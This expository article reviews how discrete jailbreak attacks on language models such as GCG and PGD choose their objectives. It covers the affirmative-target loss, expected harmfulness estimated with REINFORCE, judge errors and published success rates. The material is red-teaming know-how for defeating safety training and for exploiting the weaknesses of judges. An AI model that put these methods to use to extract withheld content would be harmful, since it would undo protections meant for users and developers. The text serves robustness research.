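# Choosing the optimization objective in discrete adversarial attacks on language models

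## How a discrete attack works and what its objective does

A discrete adversarial attack on a language model is an automated search for text that makes the model produce output its developers trained it to withhold. The search changes the text a little at a time to raise or lower a single number computed from the model, called the objective. Researchers run these attacks mainly to measure robustness, meaning how well a model's safety training holds up against someone determined to get around it. A low success rate may mean that the model is robust, but it may also mean that the objective led the search to the wrong texts.

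### Tokens, refusals and red teaming

Language models read and write tokens, which are mostly words and fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. A program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The probability of an answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it.

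Internet text contains plenty of objectionable material, and a model trained only to predict such text can reproduce that material on request. Developers train the model further so that it declines such requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and does not carry it out. After a harmful request, the model now assigns high probability to openings such as "I'm sorry" and low probability to openings such as "Sure".

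Developers then attack their own models before release, which is called red teaming, to find requests and phrasings that the models fail to refuse. Mazeika and colleagues point out that companies relied on people to do this by hand, which cannot cover the range of inputs a deployed model will receive. Automated attacks can cover more of that range. Researchers also use the results to compare defences, and some developers use the successful attacks in training.

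### The target-likelihood loss

Most comparisons on this subject use the Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) attack, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a suffix, typically 20 tokens long, which the search can alter freely. The objective is to make the model begin its answer with an affirmative target, a fixed opening that the attacker writes, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The search looks for the suffix that makes this opening most probable.

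Write q for the request, s for the suffix and y₁, …, yₘ for the tokens of the target. The loss, which the search lowers, is

L(s) = − log p(y₁ | q, s) − log p(y₂ | q, s, y₁) − … − log p(yₘ | q, s, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

Each term is the negative logarithm of one token's probability, given the request, the suffix and the target tokens before it. The sum equals the negative logarithm of the whole target's probability, so a loss of zero would mean the model is certain to begin its response with the target.

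Suppose the target is the three tokens "Sure", "here" and "is", and under some suffix the model gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.80 and 0.90. Their negative natural logarithms are 3.91, 0.22 and 0.11, which add up to a loss of 4.24. The probability of the whole target is 0.0144. If the search then swaps one suffix token and the first probability rises to 0.30 while the other two stay the same, the loss falls to 1.53 and the probability of the target rises to 0.216, so the new suffix ranks above the old one. Neither the loss nor the target's probability depends on what the model would write after "is".

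### One step of GCG

Lowering this loss would be routine if the input were an image, because an attacker could make a pixel slightly brighter and check how the loss changes. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can only replace one with another. Falcon 7B Instruct has a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, which means a 20-token suffix has about 1.3 million variants that differ from it in a single token. Testing them all at every step would take far too much computation.

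GCG uses the gradient of the loss to narrow down the possible swaps. It represents each suffix token as a one-hot vector, which has a one for the token in use and a zero for every other token in the vocabulary. The model can also compute with fractional entries, so the attack can differentiate the loss with respect to every entry. The gradient has one value for each position and token. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this value is, up to a constant for each position, a first-order estimate of how the loss would change if that token were placed there. A strongly negative value therefore suggests that the swap would lower the loss.

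The estimate is rough because it comes from the slope at the current token, while a swap jumps to a different point. Xu and colleagues add that the ranking mixes the direction of the jump with its length, so a token far away in the model's embedding space can outrank one that lies closer to the direction of steepest descent. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist candidate swaps. At each step, the 2023 configuration keeps the 256 best-ranked tokens for each position and draws 512 single-token swaps at random from that pool. It then runs the model on each resulting prompt to compute the exact loss, and carries the prompt with the lowest loss into the next step. It stops after 500 steps.

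An older method, AutoPrompt, works almost the same way as GCG, except that it chooses one position first and tests swaps only there. On a task where Vicuna-7B had to output an exact harmful string, Zou and colleagues measured 25% success for AutoPrompt and 88% for GCG with the same number of candidates per step.

The attack uses the objective twice in each step. It shortlists swaps using the objective's gradient, then chooses among them using the objective's exact value. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) depends on this separation, because it builds the shortlist from a predicted gradient, which takes less compute than the true one, but still accepts or rejects swaps by the true loss.

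*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the objective matters more for proposing swaps or for choosing among them. It compares the usual affirmative target with a new objective, built from a judge model's scores of the attacked model's actual answers. On Llama 3 8B, Geisler and colleagues proposed swaps in three ways (at random, by the gradient of the affirmative target, and by the gradient of the new objective) and chose among them by either objective. Random proposals did worst under either choice rule, so the gradients do carry information. But when the new objective chose the swaps, even random proposals beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin, and the affirmative target's gradient left little room for improvement. Geisler and colleagues suspect that 512 candidates per step are varied enough to include good swaps whichever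 gradient proposes them. The test covered only 50 requests on one model, and proposals might matter more with far fewer candidates. Still, the results suggest that anyone changing the objective in GCG should start with how it chooses among swaps.

### Projected gradient descent on tokens

Projected gradient descent (PGD), long the standard attack on image classifiers, is another way to optimize the same loss. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2024) represents each position of the suffix as a mixture of tokens, which is a row of non-negative weights that sum to one. These weights can change by small amounts, so the attack can take gradient steps on them. A step usually produces an invalid mixture, which a projection replaces with the nearest valid one. For example, if a gradient step turns weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.8,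 0.4 and −0.1, the projection returns 0.7, 0.3 and 0. A second projection limits the row's entropy, or how evenly its weight is spread, because a model may respond to an even blend of many tokens in a way that no real prompt could reproduce. At every step, the attack also takes the heaviest token at each position, computes the loss of the resulting real prompt, and keeps the best prompt found so far. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models Using Exponentiated Gradient* (2025) moves part of this control into the objective, with one term that regulates entropy and another that measures how far the mixtures are from the nearest real prompt.

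PGD also uses the objective in two ways. It updates the mixtures with the gradient and selects the prompt to return by the exact loss. Researchers can therefore change the objective in either attack while keeping the rest of the algorithm fixed, which makes controlled comparisons of objectives feasible.

### Five choices behind one success rate

Papers in this field usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets an answer that counts as harmful. Mazeika and colleagues calculate it by generating a fixed-length answer to each test prompt, using a classifier to label each answer 1 (harmful) or 0 (not harmful), and averaging the labels. The ASR depends on the search method, the objective, and three choices unrelated to how the search proceeds.

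Decoding is the rule by which a program turns next-token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same answer to a prompt every time. Most deployments instead sample at random from the model's distribution, so a second answer may differ from the first. If the first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.55 and "Sure" with probability 0.45, greedy decoding always starts with "Sorry", while sampling starts with "Sure" nearly half the time. Mazeika and colleagues followed earlier work in using greedy decoding for efficiency. Zou and colleagues used both methods. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero for ChatGPT and Claude, but drew eight answers from Google's PaLM-2 and counted a success if any of them was harmful. A prompt with a 20% chance of success on each independent draw has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once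 in eight draws.

A person or an automated system, called a judge, then decides what counts as harmful. Early judges were crude. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows Zou and colleagues' published procedure and scores an attack as successful when the answer contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "illegal". A later approach uses a language model as a classifier. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), the classifier released with HarmBench approximates human judgements about as well as GPT-4 does. Other judges use a graded rubric. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces one that records whether the model refused, then rates how convincing and how specific its answer was, each from 1 to 5. Judges also make mistakes, and the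 length of the answer can affect the score. Mazeika and colleagues found that, under phrase matching, the number of generated tokens alone could shift the ASR by up to 30%, and they fixed that number at 512.

The compute budget is the easiest of the five to overlook. With 512 candidates per step and 500 steps, GCG runs the model about 256,000 times on one request. Equal step counts don't mean equal compute either. On Vicuna 7B, Geisler and colleagues measured PGD at 28.2 steps per second, averaged over 25 prompts run in parallel, and GCG at 0.3. The reported success rate of GBDA, an older relaxation method, differs tenfold between two papers. In the 2023 GCG paper, it had 500 steps and succeeded on 4% of harmful requests to Vicuna. In the 2024 PGD paper, it had 60 seconds per prompt, carefully tuned settings and a phrase-matching judge, and it reached 40% on a version of the same model, compared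 with 83% for GCG and 87% for PGD. These two figures aren't enough to determine how much of the difference came from time, tuning or the judge.

Studies also use different requests, and three collections recur. AdvBench, released with GCG, contains 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. HarmBench has 510 behaviours, 110 of them with images, and a fixed procedure for generating and judging answers. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) provides forbidden questions with factually checkable answers and an automated evaluator that scores how useful each reply is.

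The following results all come from GCG with a fixed affirmative target on Llama 2 7B. The last two are from Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026). *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* studies models that can stop computing at an earlier layer, but both figures are for the full model with its original weights unchanged.

| Source | Requests | Who judges | Steps | ASR |
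|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | people, where needed | 500 | 56% |
| Geisler and colleagues (2025) | 200 from HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 500 | 32% |
| Najmuldeen and Mousavi | 50 from HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 150 | 44% |
| Najmuldeen and Mousavi | 50 from AdvBench | HarmBench classifier | 150 | 54% |

Every row uses nominally the same search and objective, yet the success rate ranges from 32% to 56%. The shorter attack scores higher than the longer one on HarmBench requests, but chance could account for a good part of that difference, because there are only 50 requests and the standard error is about seven percentage points. An improvement of ten or fifteen points is therefore weak evidence for a new objective unless the same paper also ran the old objective with everything else unchanged.

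Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) observe in *TROPT* that new optimizers often come with their own objectives, so it is unclear which of the two produced the reported gain. For that reason, they compared 14 optimizers on equal compute. Their software framework divides an attack into model, loss, optimizer, and inputs with their targets, so that a researcher can replace one part and keep the others. Anyone testing objectives likewise needs to keep the optimizer fixed. Isolating the objective's effect is harder when the objective is a judge's score, because the judge then both guides the attack and evaluates it. Mazeika and colleagues warn that evaluating an attack on the metric it optimized invites gaming.

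### Why a fixed opening, and why it persists

In half of AdvBench, the task is to make the model output a given string, so the probability of that string is the probability of success, and the target-likelihood loss is exactly the right objective. In the other half, any real attempt at the harmful task counts as success, so the attack needs a proxy objective. Zou and colleagues considered several before choosing the likelihood of an affirmative opening to the response.

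The attack maximizes the likelihood of an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it, rather than a complete harmful answer or the first token alone. A complete answer is a poor target because a request has many adequate answers, and others may be far more natural for the attacked model than the one the attacker wrote. An answer written for one request is also no use in the search for a single suffix that works on many. Targeting only the first token had often been enough in attacks on models that also take images, but in a text-only attack, a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke also makes "Sure" more likely. Repeating the request in the target at least partly prevents this. The choice of target also relies on an intuition, borrowed from people who wrote jailbreaks by hand, that a model that has begun to comply enters a kind of mode in which it continues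 to comply.

This loss had considerable practical advantages. The attacker already knows the target text, so one pass through the model gives the probabilities of all its tokens without generating anything. The loss is differentiable, which GCG requires for its shortlist. The search also needed no judge, at a time when researchers still commonly scored answers with lists of phrases. Generating a full reply for each of 512 candidates at every step, and grading them all with another model, would have multiplied the compute for an attack that already used a lot of it.

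Three years on, most people still use the affirmative opening as the objective. Geisler and colleagues wrote in 2025 that virtually all optimization-based jailbreak attacks used it. They propose a replacement because the answer is often harmless even when the opening is likely. Xu and colleagues, who also set out to replace it, call it "the standard jailbreak loss function". Najmuldeen and Mousavi, who study early stopping, needed an attack that readers would recognize, so they used GCG in its 2023 configuration, with the predefined affirmative continuation. Alternatives exist, and TROPT alone ships with 16 losses. Ben-Tov and Sharif find that several of the newer objectives have proved effective against defences but have not become standard in the common benchmarks for attacks and defences, which they think risks a false sense of security.

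## Theory: what target likelihood measures and what it leaves out

The affirmative opening is a proxy, so its usefulness depends on how closely it tracks the attacker's real objective, the probability that the model gives any harmful answer. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) formalizes that probability as an "oracle" objective and shows where the usual loss differs from it.

### The ideal objective

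Suppose a judge labels every possible answer to a request q as harmful (1) or not (0), and let H be the set of all answers labelled 1. The ideal loss for a suffix s is

− log Σ p(y | q, s), summed over every answer y in H.

This loss is low whenever the model is likely to give some harmful answer, whichever one it is. Zhu and colleagues point out that the logarithm is outside the sum, whereas fine-tuning a model on a set of examples puts it inside. The two forms can rank suffixes differently. Suppose H contains two answers. One suffix gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.0001, and another gives each of them 0.05. The sums are 0.5001 and 0.1, so the first suffix gets a harmful answer five times as often and has the lower ideal loss. Adding the logarithms instead gives −9.9 and −6.0, which ranks the second suffix higher because one very unlikely answer lowers the first suffix's total. The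 logarithm belongs outside the sum because an attacker needs only one of the answers.

Nobody can compute the ideal sum exactly. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, the number of possible 512-token answers has more than 2,400 digits. Even if only a tiny fraction of them are harmful, there are too many to run through a model and a judge. An attacker can estimate the sum by sampling answers and counting the harmful ones, but this takes a lot of computation. If the true probability is 0.07, an estimate from 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.026. To get even this rough an estimate for each of its 512 candidates, GCG would have to generate 51,200 answers per step.

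### What the probability of an opening adds up

The target-likelihood loss replaces H with a different set, the answers that begin with the target t. The probability of any such answer is the probability of t times the probability of what follows, and the probabilities of everything that could follow add up to one. Therefore

p(t | q, s) = Σ p(t followed by c | q, s), summed over every continuation c.

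The target's likelihood is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that begin with it, whether they continue harmfully or harmlessly. For example, if a request for a bread recipe stands in for a harmful request and the target is "Sure, here is a recipe for bread", the sum includes answers that give the recipe, answers that stop after the opening, and answers that turn into a joke. Zhu and colleagues call the second kind incomplete and the third unfaithful. An equal increase in the probability of any of these answers lowers the loss by the same amount. Geisler and colleagues report a case on Gemma 1.1 7B in which GCG found a suffix that gave the target opening a probability above 60%, but the model then completed its answer harmlessly.

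Every answer either begins with the target or doesn't, so the probability of harm splits into two parts:

P(harm) = P(prefix) × P(harm given prefix) + P(no prefix) × P(harm given no prefix).

The suffix affects every term, but the loss, − log P(prefix), depends on only one of them. Two invented prompts show how much that can matter.

| | P(prefix) | P(harm given prefix) | P(harm given no prefix) | P(harm) | Loss |
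|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.068 | 0.51 |
| Prompt B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.385 | 3.00 |

For prompt A, the two parts are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008. For prompt B, they are 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 and 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. GCG would keep A and discard B, although B produces harmful answers more than five times as often. Even reducing A's loss to zero would raise its P(harm) to only 0.1 if the other two probabilities stayed the same.

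The same formula shows when the proxy works. Let a be P(harm given prefix) and b be P(harm given no prefix). Then P(harm) = b + P(prefix) × (a − b), so if a and b stay fixed, raising P(prefix) raises P(harm) only when a is larger than b. The intuition that a model keeps complying once it has begun amounts to assuming that a is close to 1 and b is close to 0, in which case P(harm) and P(prefix) are nearly equal.

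Researchers can estimate a directly by prefilling, which means writing the target into the model's answer and letting the model continue. The continuations are samples from the model's distribution conditional on the target, so the fraction that are harmful estimates a. Zhu and colleagues choose their replacement targets partly by this estimate.

Under greedy decoding, a prompt has only one answer. If the loss is below 0.69, the target has a probability above one half. Each of its tokens then also has a probability above one half, given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding is certain to produce the target. Prompt A meets that condition, but its loss does not indicate whether the text after the target is harmful.

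### Consistency

Carlini and Wagner (2017) faced a similar choice of objective when attacking image classifiers. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they looked for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier give it a chosen wrong label. They compared seven objectives, each meant to reach zero exactly when the attack succeeds, and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst.

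Two of the seven objectives measure how far the chosen label falls below the highest-scoring other label. One uses the classifier's final probabilities, and the other uses its logits, the raw scores from which it computes those probabilities. Turning scores into probabilities preserves their order, so the two objectives reach zero on exactly the same images. On 1,000 handwritten-digit cases of average difficulty, the attack succeeded every time with the logit version but in only 44% to 74% of cases with the probability version, depending on how it kept pixel values within their valid range.

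Carlini and Wagner attribute a similar failure in other probability-based objectives to the objectives' slope, which was about a millionth at the original image and about one half at the nearest successful adversarial image. The search has to balance the objective against the size of the change to the image, and no fixed weight works well at both images.

An objective can therefore define success correctly and still be hard to optimize. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, consider inconsistent loss functions a deeper problem. They broke thirteen published defences, almost all of which had originally been evaluated with attacks adapted to the defence, and concluded that an attack's loss function should be consistent, meaning that better values always give a strictly stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even an optimizer guaranteed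 to find the optimum may return an attack that fails. They list consistency among the themes of their attacks on five of the thirteen defences.

Geisler and colleagues apply the same test to the affirmative objective and conclude that it is inconsistent. Prompt A, for example, has a much better loss than prompt B but is a much weaker attack. A faster search or more compute can't fix this, because the objective would still favor prompts like A.

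### Misspecified and overconstrained

Zhu and colleagues find that the affirmative objective is misspecified, because answers that aren't harmful can achieve its best value, and overconstrained, because it requires more than a harmful answer needs. For example, Llama 3 usually opens with "Here" rather than "Sure", so part of the optimization in an attack that targets "Sure" goes toward changing the model's style.

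Misspecification appears in the decomposition as a low P(harm given prefix). Overconstraint can appear either as a prefix so unnatural for the model that the search never makes it likely, or as harmful answers that begin some other way. Of prompt B's 0.385 probability of harm, 0.38 comes from answers that don't begin with the target, which the loss doesn't measure.

Lengthening the target reduces misspecification but excludes more harmful answers, and shortening it does the reverse. If the target is a complete harmful answer, every match is harmful. But if that answer is 200 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, which is generous, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. A model that regularly gives useful harmful answers may never produce that one. An empty target matches the start of every answer, so it neither constrains nor guides the search.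 A short opening lies between these extremes, and its best length depends on how the attacked model behaves after it.

Unlimited optimization would overcome overconstraint but not misspecification. If every answer that began with the target were harmful, pushing P(prefix) to 1 would also push P(harm) to 1. Real attacks stop well before P(prefix) reaches 1, and an overconstrained loss can make them discard prompts like B during the search.

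### Expected harmfulness and its gradient

The alternative is to score whole answers. Let h(y) be a judge's score for answer y, zero for a harmless answer and higher for a more harmful one. The expected harmfulness of a suffix is the average score over everything the model might answer, weighted by probability:

J(s) = Σ p(y | q, s) h(y), summed over all answers y.

If the judge scores responses only 0 or 1, J(s) is P(harm), and the ideal objective is to minimize − log J(s). A graded judge extends this to degrees of harm.

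Target likelihood is also a special case of J(s), in which the judge gives 1 to every answer that begins with "Sure, here is" and 0 to every other answer. J(s) then equals P(prefix), so standard GCG already maximizes expected harmfulness as scored by this judge. The objective is misspecified because the judge accepts harmless answers that begin with the prefix (false positives), and overconstrained because it rejects harmful answers that begin differently (false negatives).

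In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) score a prompt by its most harmful sampled answer instead of the average over answers. This suits an attacker who can ask repeatedly and keep the best reply. The average has the advantage of a simple gradient.

Deriving that gradient takes one extra step compared with the image case. Some image defences add random noise to the input, and Tramèr and colleagues describe the standard response, which is to average the gradient over many draws of the noise. That works because the attacker's changes don't affect which noise the defence draws. In a language model, the suffix affects which answers come up. It has no effect on the score of an answer already written, so differentiating the sampled scores gives zero every time. The solution starts from the identity ∇p = p ∇log p, which is the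 chain rule for the logarithm rearranged. Applied to each term of J(s), it gives

∇J(s) = Σ h(y) ∇p(y | q, s) = Σ p(y | q, s) h(y) ∇log p(y | q, s).

The last sum is an average over the model's own answers. An attacker can estimate it by sampling answers and scoring each one with the judge. The attacker then computes the same likelihood gradient for each answer that GCG computes for its target, and averages these gradients with the scores as weights. The judge only has to return a number, so it needn't be differentiable. This estimator is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 for reinforcement learning. Geisler and colleagues built their attack on it.

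Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, state the conditions for this result:

- The answer probabilities must be differentiable in s, which the fractional one-hot vectors of GCG provide.
- Every suffix must allow the same set of possible answers. A language model's full distribution satisfies this, because it gives every token some probability. Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, does not, because the prompt affects which tokens it discards. Xu, Wang and colleagues use top-p sampling in their final evaluation, so their theorem and their test concern slightly different distributions.
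- The score must not depend directly on the suffix. Geisler and colleagues meet this condition by giving the judge the original request without the suffix.
- The derivative must pass inside the sum, which it always does when answers have a maximum length.

### The reweighting identity

Expected harmfulness and target likelihood look like rival objectives. Xu, Wang and colleagues prove that their gradients agree if the attacker picks the targets in a particular way. They define a new distribution over answers, which multiplies each answer's probability by its harm score and rescales the results to add up to one:

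π(y) = p(y | q, s) h(y) / J(s).

An answer has a high probability under π only if it is both likely under the model and harmful. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.90 (score 0), gives a vague answer with probability 0.09 (score 0.5) and gives a full answer with probability 0.01 (score 1). J(s) is then 0.045 + 0.01 = 0.055. Under π, the refusal has probability 0, the vague answer 0.82 and the full answer 0.18.

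The proof takes one line. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so, as long as J(s) is above zero,

∇log J(s) = ∇J(s) / J(s) = Σ [p(y | q, s) h(y) / J(s)] ∇log p(y | q, s) = Σ π(y) ∇log p(y | q, s).

The left side is the direction in which expected harmfulness rises fastest. The right side is the average of ordinary target-likelihood gradients over targets sampled from π. Taking the logarithm rescales the gradient by 1/J(s) but does not change its direction. GCG's shortlist depends only on the ranking of the gradient's entries, so it is the same for J(s) and log J(s).

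Target likelihood is therefore a sound objective at any suffix, provided the targets come from π at that suffix. This condition matters because π changes during the search. Suppose the search in the example lowers the probability of the refusal to 0.50 and brings the vague answer to 0.10 and the full answer to 0.40. J(s) is now 0.45, and π assigns 0.11 to the vague answer and 0.89 to the full one. An attacker who fixed the vague answer as the target at the start, when it was the best choice, would still be optimizing for it.

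An attack with one fixed target follows only the gradient of that target's likelihood. In general, this gradient matches the gradient of log J(s) only when the target accounts for all of the harm the model might produce. Geisler and colleagues similarly describe the affirmative objective as a biased estimate of expected harmfulness, based on always sampling the same answer and giving it a score of 1.

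The identity concerns gradients, while GCG swaps whole tokens. A standard result, Jensen's inequality, covers part of the difference. Suppose the attacker draws targets from π at the current suffix s₀ and considers a new suffix s. Then

log J(s) − log J(s₀) ≥ the average over π of [log p(y | q, s) − log p(y | q, s₀)].

So if a swap raises the average log-likelihood of those targets, it raises the log of expected harmfulness by at least as much, however large the change to the prompt. The converse doesn't hold. A swap that makes one harmful answer very likely and the others very unlikely can raise J(s) while lowering the average, which is how the two forms of the ideal loss disagreed earlier. The inequality also assumes the exact average over π, but an attack that uses a handful of sampled targets has only a noisy estimate of it.

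### Limits of the theory

How well expected harmfulness measures harm depends on the judge. Geisler and colleagues show that expected harmfulness equals the true probability of harm if the judge is calibrated, which here means that its score for each answer is the probability that the answer is harmful. That condition is demanding, and an attack doesn't strictly need it, because the search only has to rank prompts correctly. Suppose a judge flags 95% of harmful answers and 20% of harmless ones, whatever the prompt. If the true probability of harm is about 0.07 for prompt A and 0.39 for prompt B, the judge would score them at 0.25 and 0.49. Both scores are too high, but they are in the right order, so the errors don't mislead the search.

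Judge errors that vary with the prompt are dangerous because the search will find them. If some suffix leads the model to write harmless parodies that the same judge flags 90% of the time, that suffix scores about 0.90 with almost no real harm and beats both prompts. The judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers offers limited reassurance, since an attack selects for answers the judge gets wrong.

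The theory also doesn't establish that a search will find a successful prompt. Consistency concerns how an objective ranks prompts, and Carlini and Wagner's comparison shows that two objectives with identical conditions for success can give very different results in practice. When the affirmative target's loss falls from 20 to 18, GCG can measure the improvement and build on it, even if the model still refuses every time. With a 0-or-1 judge and a few sampled answers, the estimated expected harmfulness of both prompts would be zero, which gives the search no direction. The affirmative target could therefore work better than a consistent objective, at least early in a search with a limited budget. Only experiments can settle whether this advantage outweighs its inconsistency.

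The most practical difficulty is that safety-trained models refuse nearly everything at the start of an attack, so J(s) is tiny. If J(s) is 0.001, a batch of four answers has about a 0.4% chance of containing a harmful one, and even a batch of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none. If every score in a batch is zero, the gradient estimate is zero too.

Xu, Wang and colleagues argue that sampling from π avoids this problem, because π puts no weight on harmless answers. The simplest way to obtain those samples is to draw answers from the model and keep each one with a probability equal to its score, but this takes an average of 1/J(s) attempts per target, or 1,000 in this case. Xu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that direct sampling is hard when harmful answers are rare, and their attack builds substitute targets from the model's own outputs. The identity motivates this method but doesn't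 guarantee that it works, because the substitutes don't come from π.

Geisler and colleagues address the same problem by adding a ready-made answer to the samples, either one from an earlier successful attack or the affirmative target itself. They argue that this bias is key to an efficient attack, but it weakens the objective's consistency. The exact expected harmfulness is consistent if the judge is sound. They compute the loss from at most four answers, chosen partly by hand, and describe it as "not strictly consistent".

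## What happens when the target loss is low

The most direct way to check the target-likelihood objective is to record each attack prompt's loss, generate the model's answer, and see whether the answer is harmful. If the loss is a good proxy, low-loss prompts should usually succeed and high-loss prompts should usually fail.

### A refusal behind a low loss

Liao and Sun (2024) made this check on Llama 2 7B Chat in *AmpleGCG*. They ran GCG on one randomly chosen AdvBench request and generated an answer for every candidate suffix the search had tried, not only the one it returned. Some low-loss suffixes failed, and at each step many suffixes with a higher loss succeeded. A lower loss still improved a suffix's chances of success.

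Liao and Sun then ran the same comparison on 30 requests. They counted an answer as harmful only if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals and a separate model rated it harmful. The lowest-loss suffix, which is the one GCG normally returns, succeeded on 20% of the requests. When they counted a request as broken if any candidate succeeded, the figure rose to 77%. So on 17 of the 30 requests, GCG had tried a working suffix but returned one that failed.

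The comparison is uneven because the lowest-loss suffix gets one attempt per request, while the full set of candidates gets up to 256,000. With that many attempts, even a judge that rarely makes mistakes could count some failures as successes. But Liao and Sun found an average of about 12,300 different successful suffixes for each broken request, too many for rare mistakes to explain. This count also implies that a suffix drawn at random from all the candidates would have succeeded roughly 4% of the time. Choosing by loss did about five times better, so the loss is informative.

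Attackers still choose suffixes this way. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) improves GCG's search for suffixes that also work on other models, and picks the final suffix partly by its loss on the model used in the search. It lists as a limitation that such measures may not predict success on a model with different training or refusal behaviour. The failures Liao and Sun reported are more basic because they occurred on the same model that supplied the loss.

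To find out why, they examined failed suffixes with a low loss. At each position in the target, they gave the model all the earlier target tokens and recorded how highly it ranked the next one. The target token ranked at or near the top from the second position on, but much lower at the first. When the model wrote its own answer, it began with something like "Sorry" and continued the refusal.

Two invented suffixes and a 20-token target show how the total can hide this.

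| | P(first token) | P(each later token) | Loss | Mean loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix C | 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.30 | 0.21 |
| Suffix D | 0.60 | 0.80 | 4.75 | 0.24 |

GCG would keep C because it has the lower loss. But under greedy decoding, C leads to a refusal, because "Sure" has a probability of only 0.02 and "Sorry" is much more likely. With D, the model produces the entire target, because every target token has a probability above one half. C has the lower loss because of the 19 later tokens, whose probabilities are calculated as if the model had already written "Sure". Liao and Sun connect this to exposure bias, a known problem that arises because language models learn to predict the next token of correct text but have to continue their own text when they generate.

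C's total loss of 4.30 is low only by comparison, since it still corresponds to a target probability of about 1.4%. Failures like this one are therefore weak evidence about whether "Sure, here is" is a good target, because the model never produced it. Liao and Sun tried to fix this by giving the first few tokens more weight in the loss, but the failures persisted.

### Harmless answers after the target

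Zhu and colleagues studied what happens when the model does produce the target. They made 800 GCG attempts with the usual affirmative target, covering 50 highly harmful AdvBench requests and four models, and labelled every answer by hand. An answer counted as a success if it agreed to the request, was complete, and was faithful to the request, meaning on-topic, detailed and realistic. They sorted the failures into three types. Direct refusals decline from the start. Incomplete answers stop or back out after an affirmative opening. Unfaithful answers turn the request into something harmless, such as a joke or advice for a video game.

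Roughly 90% of attempts on each model failed. Zhu and colleagues grouped the attempts by final loss. Direct refusals became less common as the loss fell, so the optimization was having its intended effect. But incomplete and unfaithful answers became more common, and the failure rate stayed above 80% even at low loss.

They also broke down GCG's results by suffix length, this time using an automated judge. Longer suffixes generally let the search reach a lower loss, so the comparison shows what further optimization achieves. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives harmful answers as a share of all answers that weren't direct refusals.

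| Model | Suffix tokens | Harmful | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful | Harmful share of non-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% | 47% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40 | 26.1% | 49.7% | 0.0% | 24.1% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20 | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40 | 16.4% | 37.3% | 21.8% | 24.5% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% | 32% |
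| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 16.5% | 48.8% | 17.3% | 17.3% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40 | 9.5% | 5.3% | 11.6% | 73.7% | 10% |

With 20-token suffixes, Llama 2 and Gemma 2 look almost equally robust, but they resist the attack in different ways. Llama 2 usually refused outright, and doubling the suffix length cut its refusals by about a third and doubled the attack's success rate. Gemma 2 almost never refused outright, but about nine in ten of its answers were harmless, and the longer suffix made no difference.

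The last column is a rough estimate of P(harm given prefix), since most answers that aren't refusals begin with the target. The estimate barely changes with suffix length. On Llama 2, about half of these answers were harmful, so making the target more likely was worthwhile. On Gemma 2, only about a tenth were harmful, and GCG had already eliminated nearly all the refusals. The judge agreed with the human labels less often on Gemma 2 than on Llama 2, but that doesn't explain such a large gap between the two models.

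Zhu and colleagues suggest that newer models have learned to correct themselves after an affirmative opening. Developers may have included the standard openings in safety training to teach models to avoid them or recover from them. This is conjecture, but it would explain why a target that worked reasonably well on Llama 2 works so badly on Gemma 2.

Results were similar when GCG could write the whole 40-token prompt instead of adding a suffix to the request. Direct refusals disappeared or nearly disappeared on every model except Llama 3, where they fell to 16%. The success rate reached 42% on Llama 2 and 47% on Llama 3.1, but only 14% on Llama 3 and 7% on Gemma 2. However, these prompts didn't have to contain the request, which is another reason the model might answer a different question.

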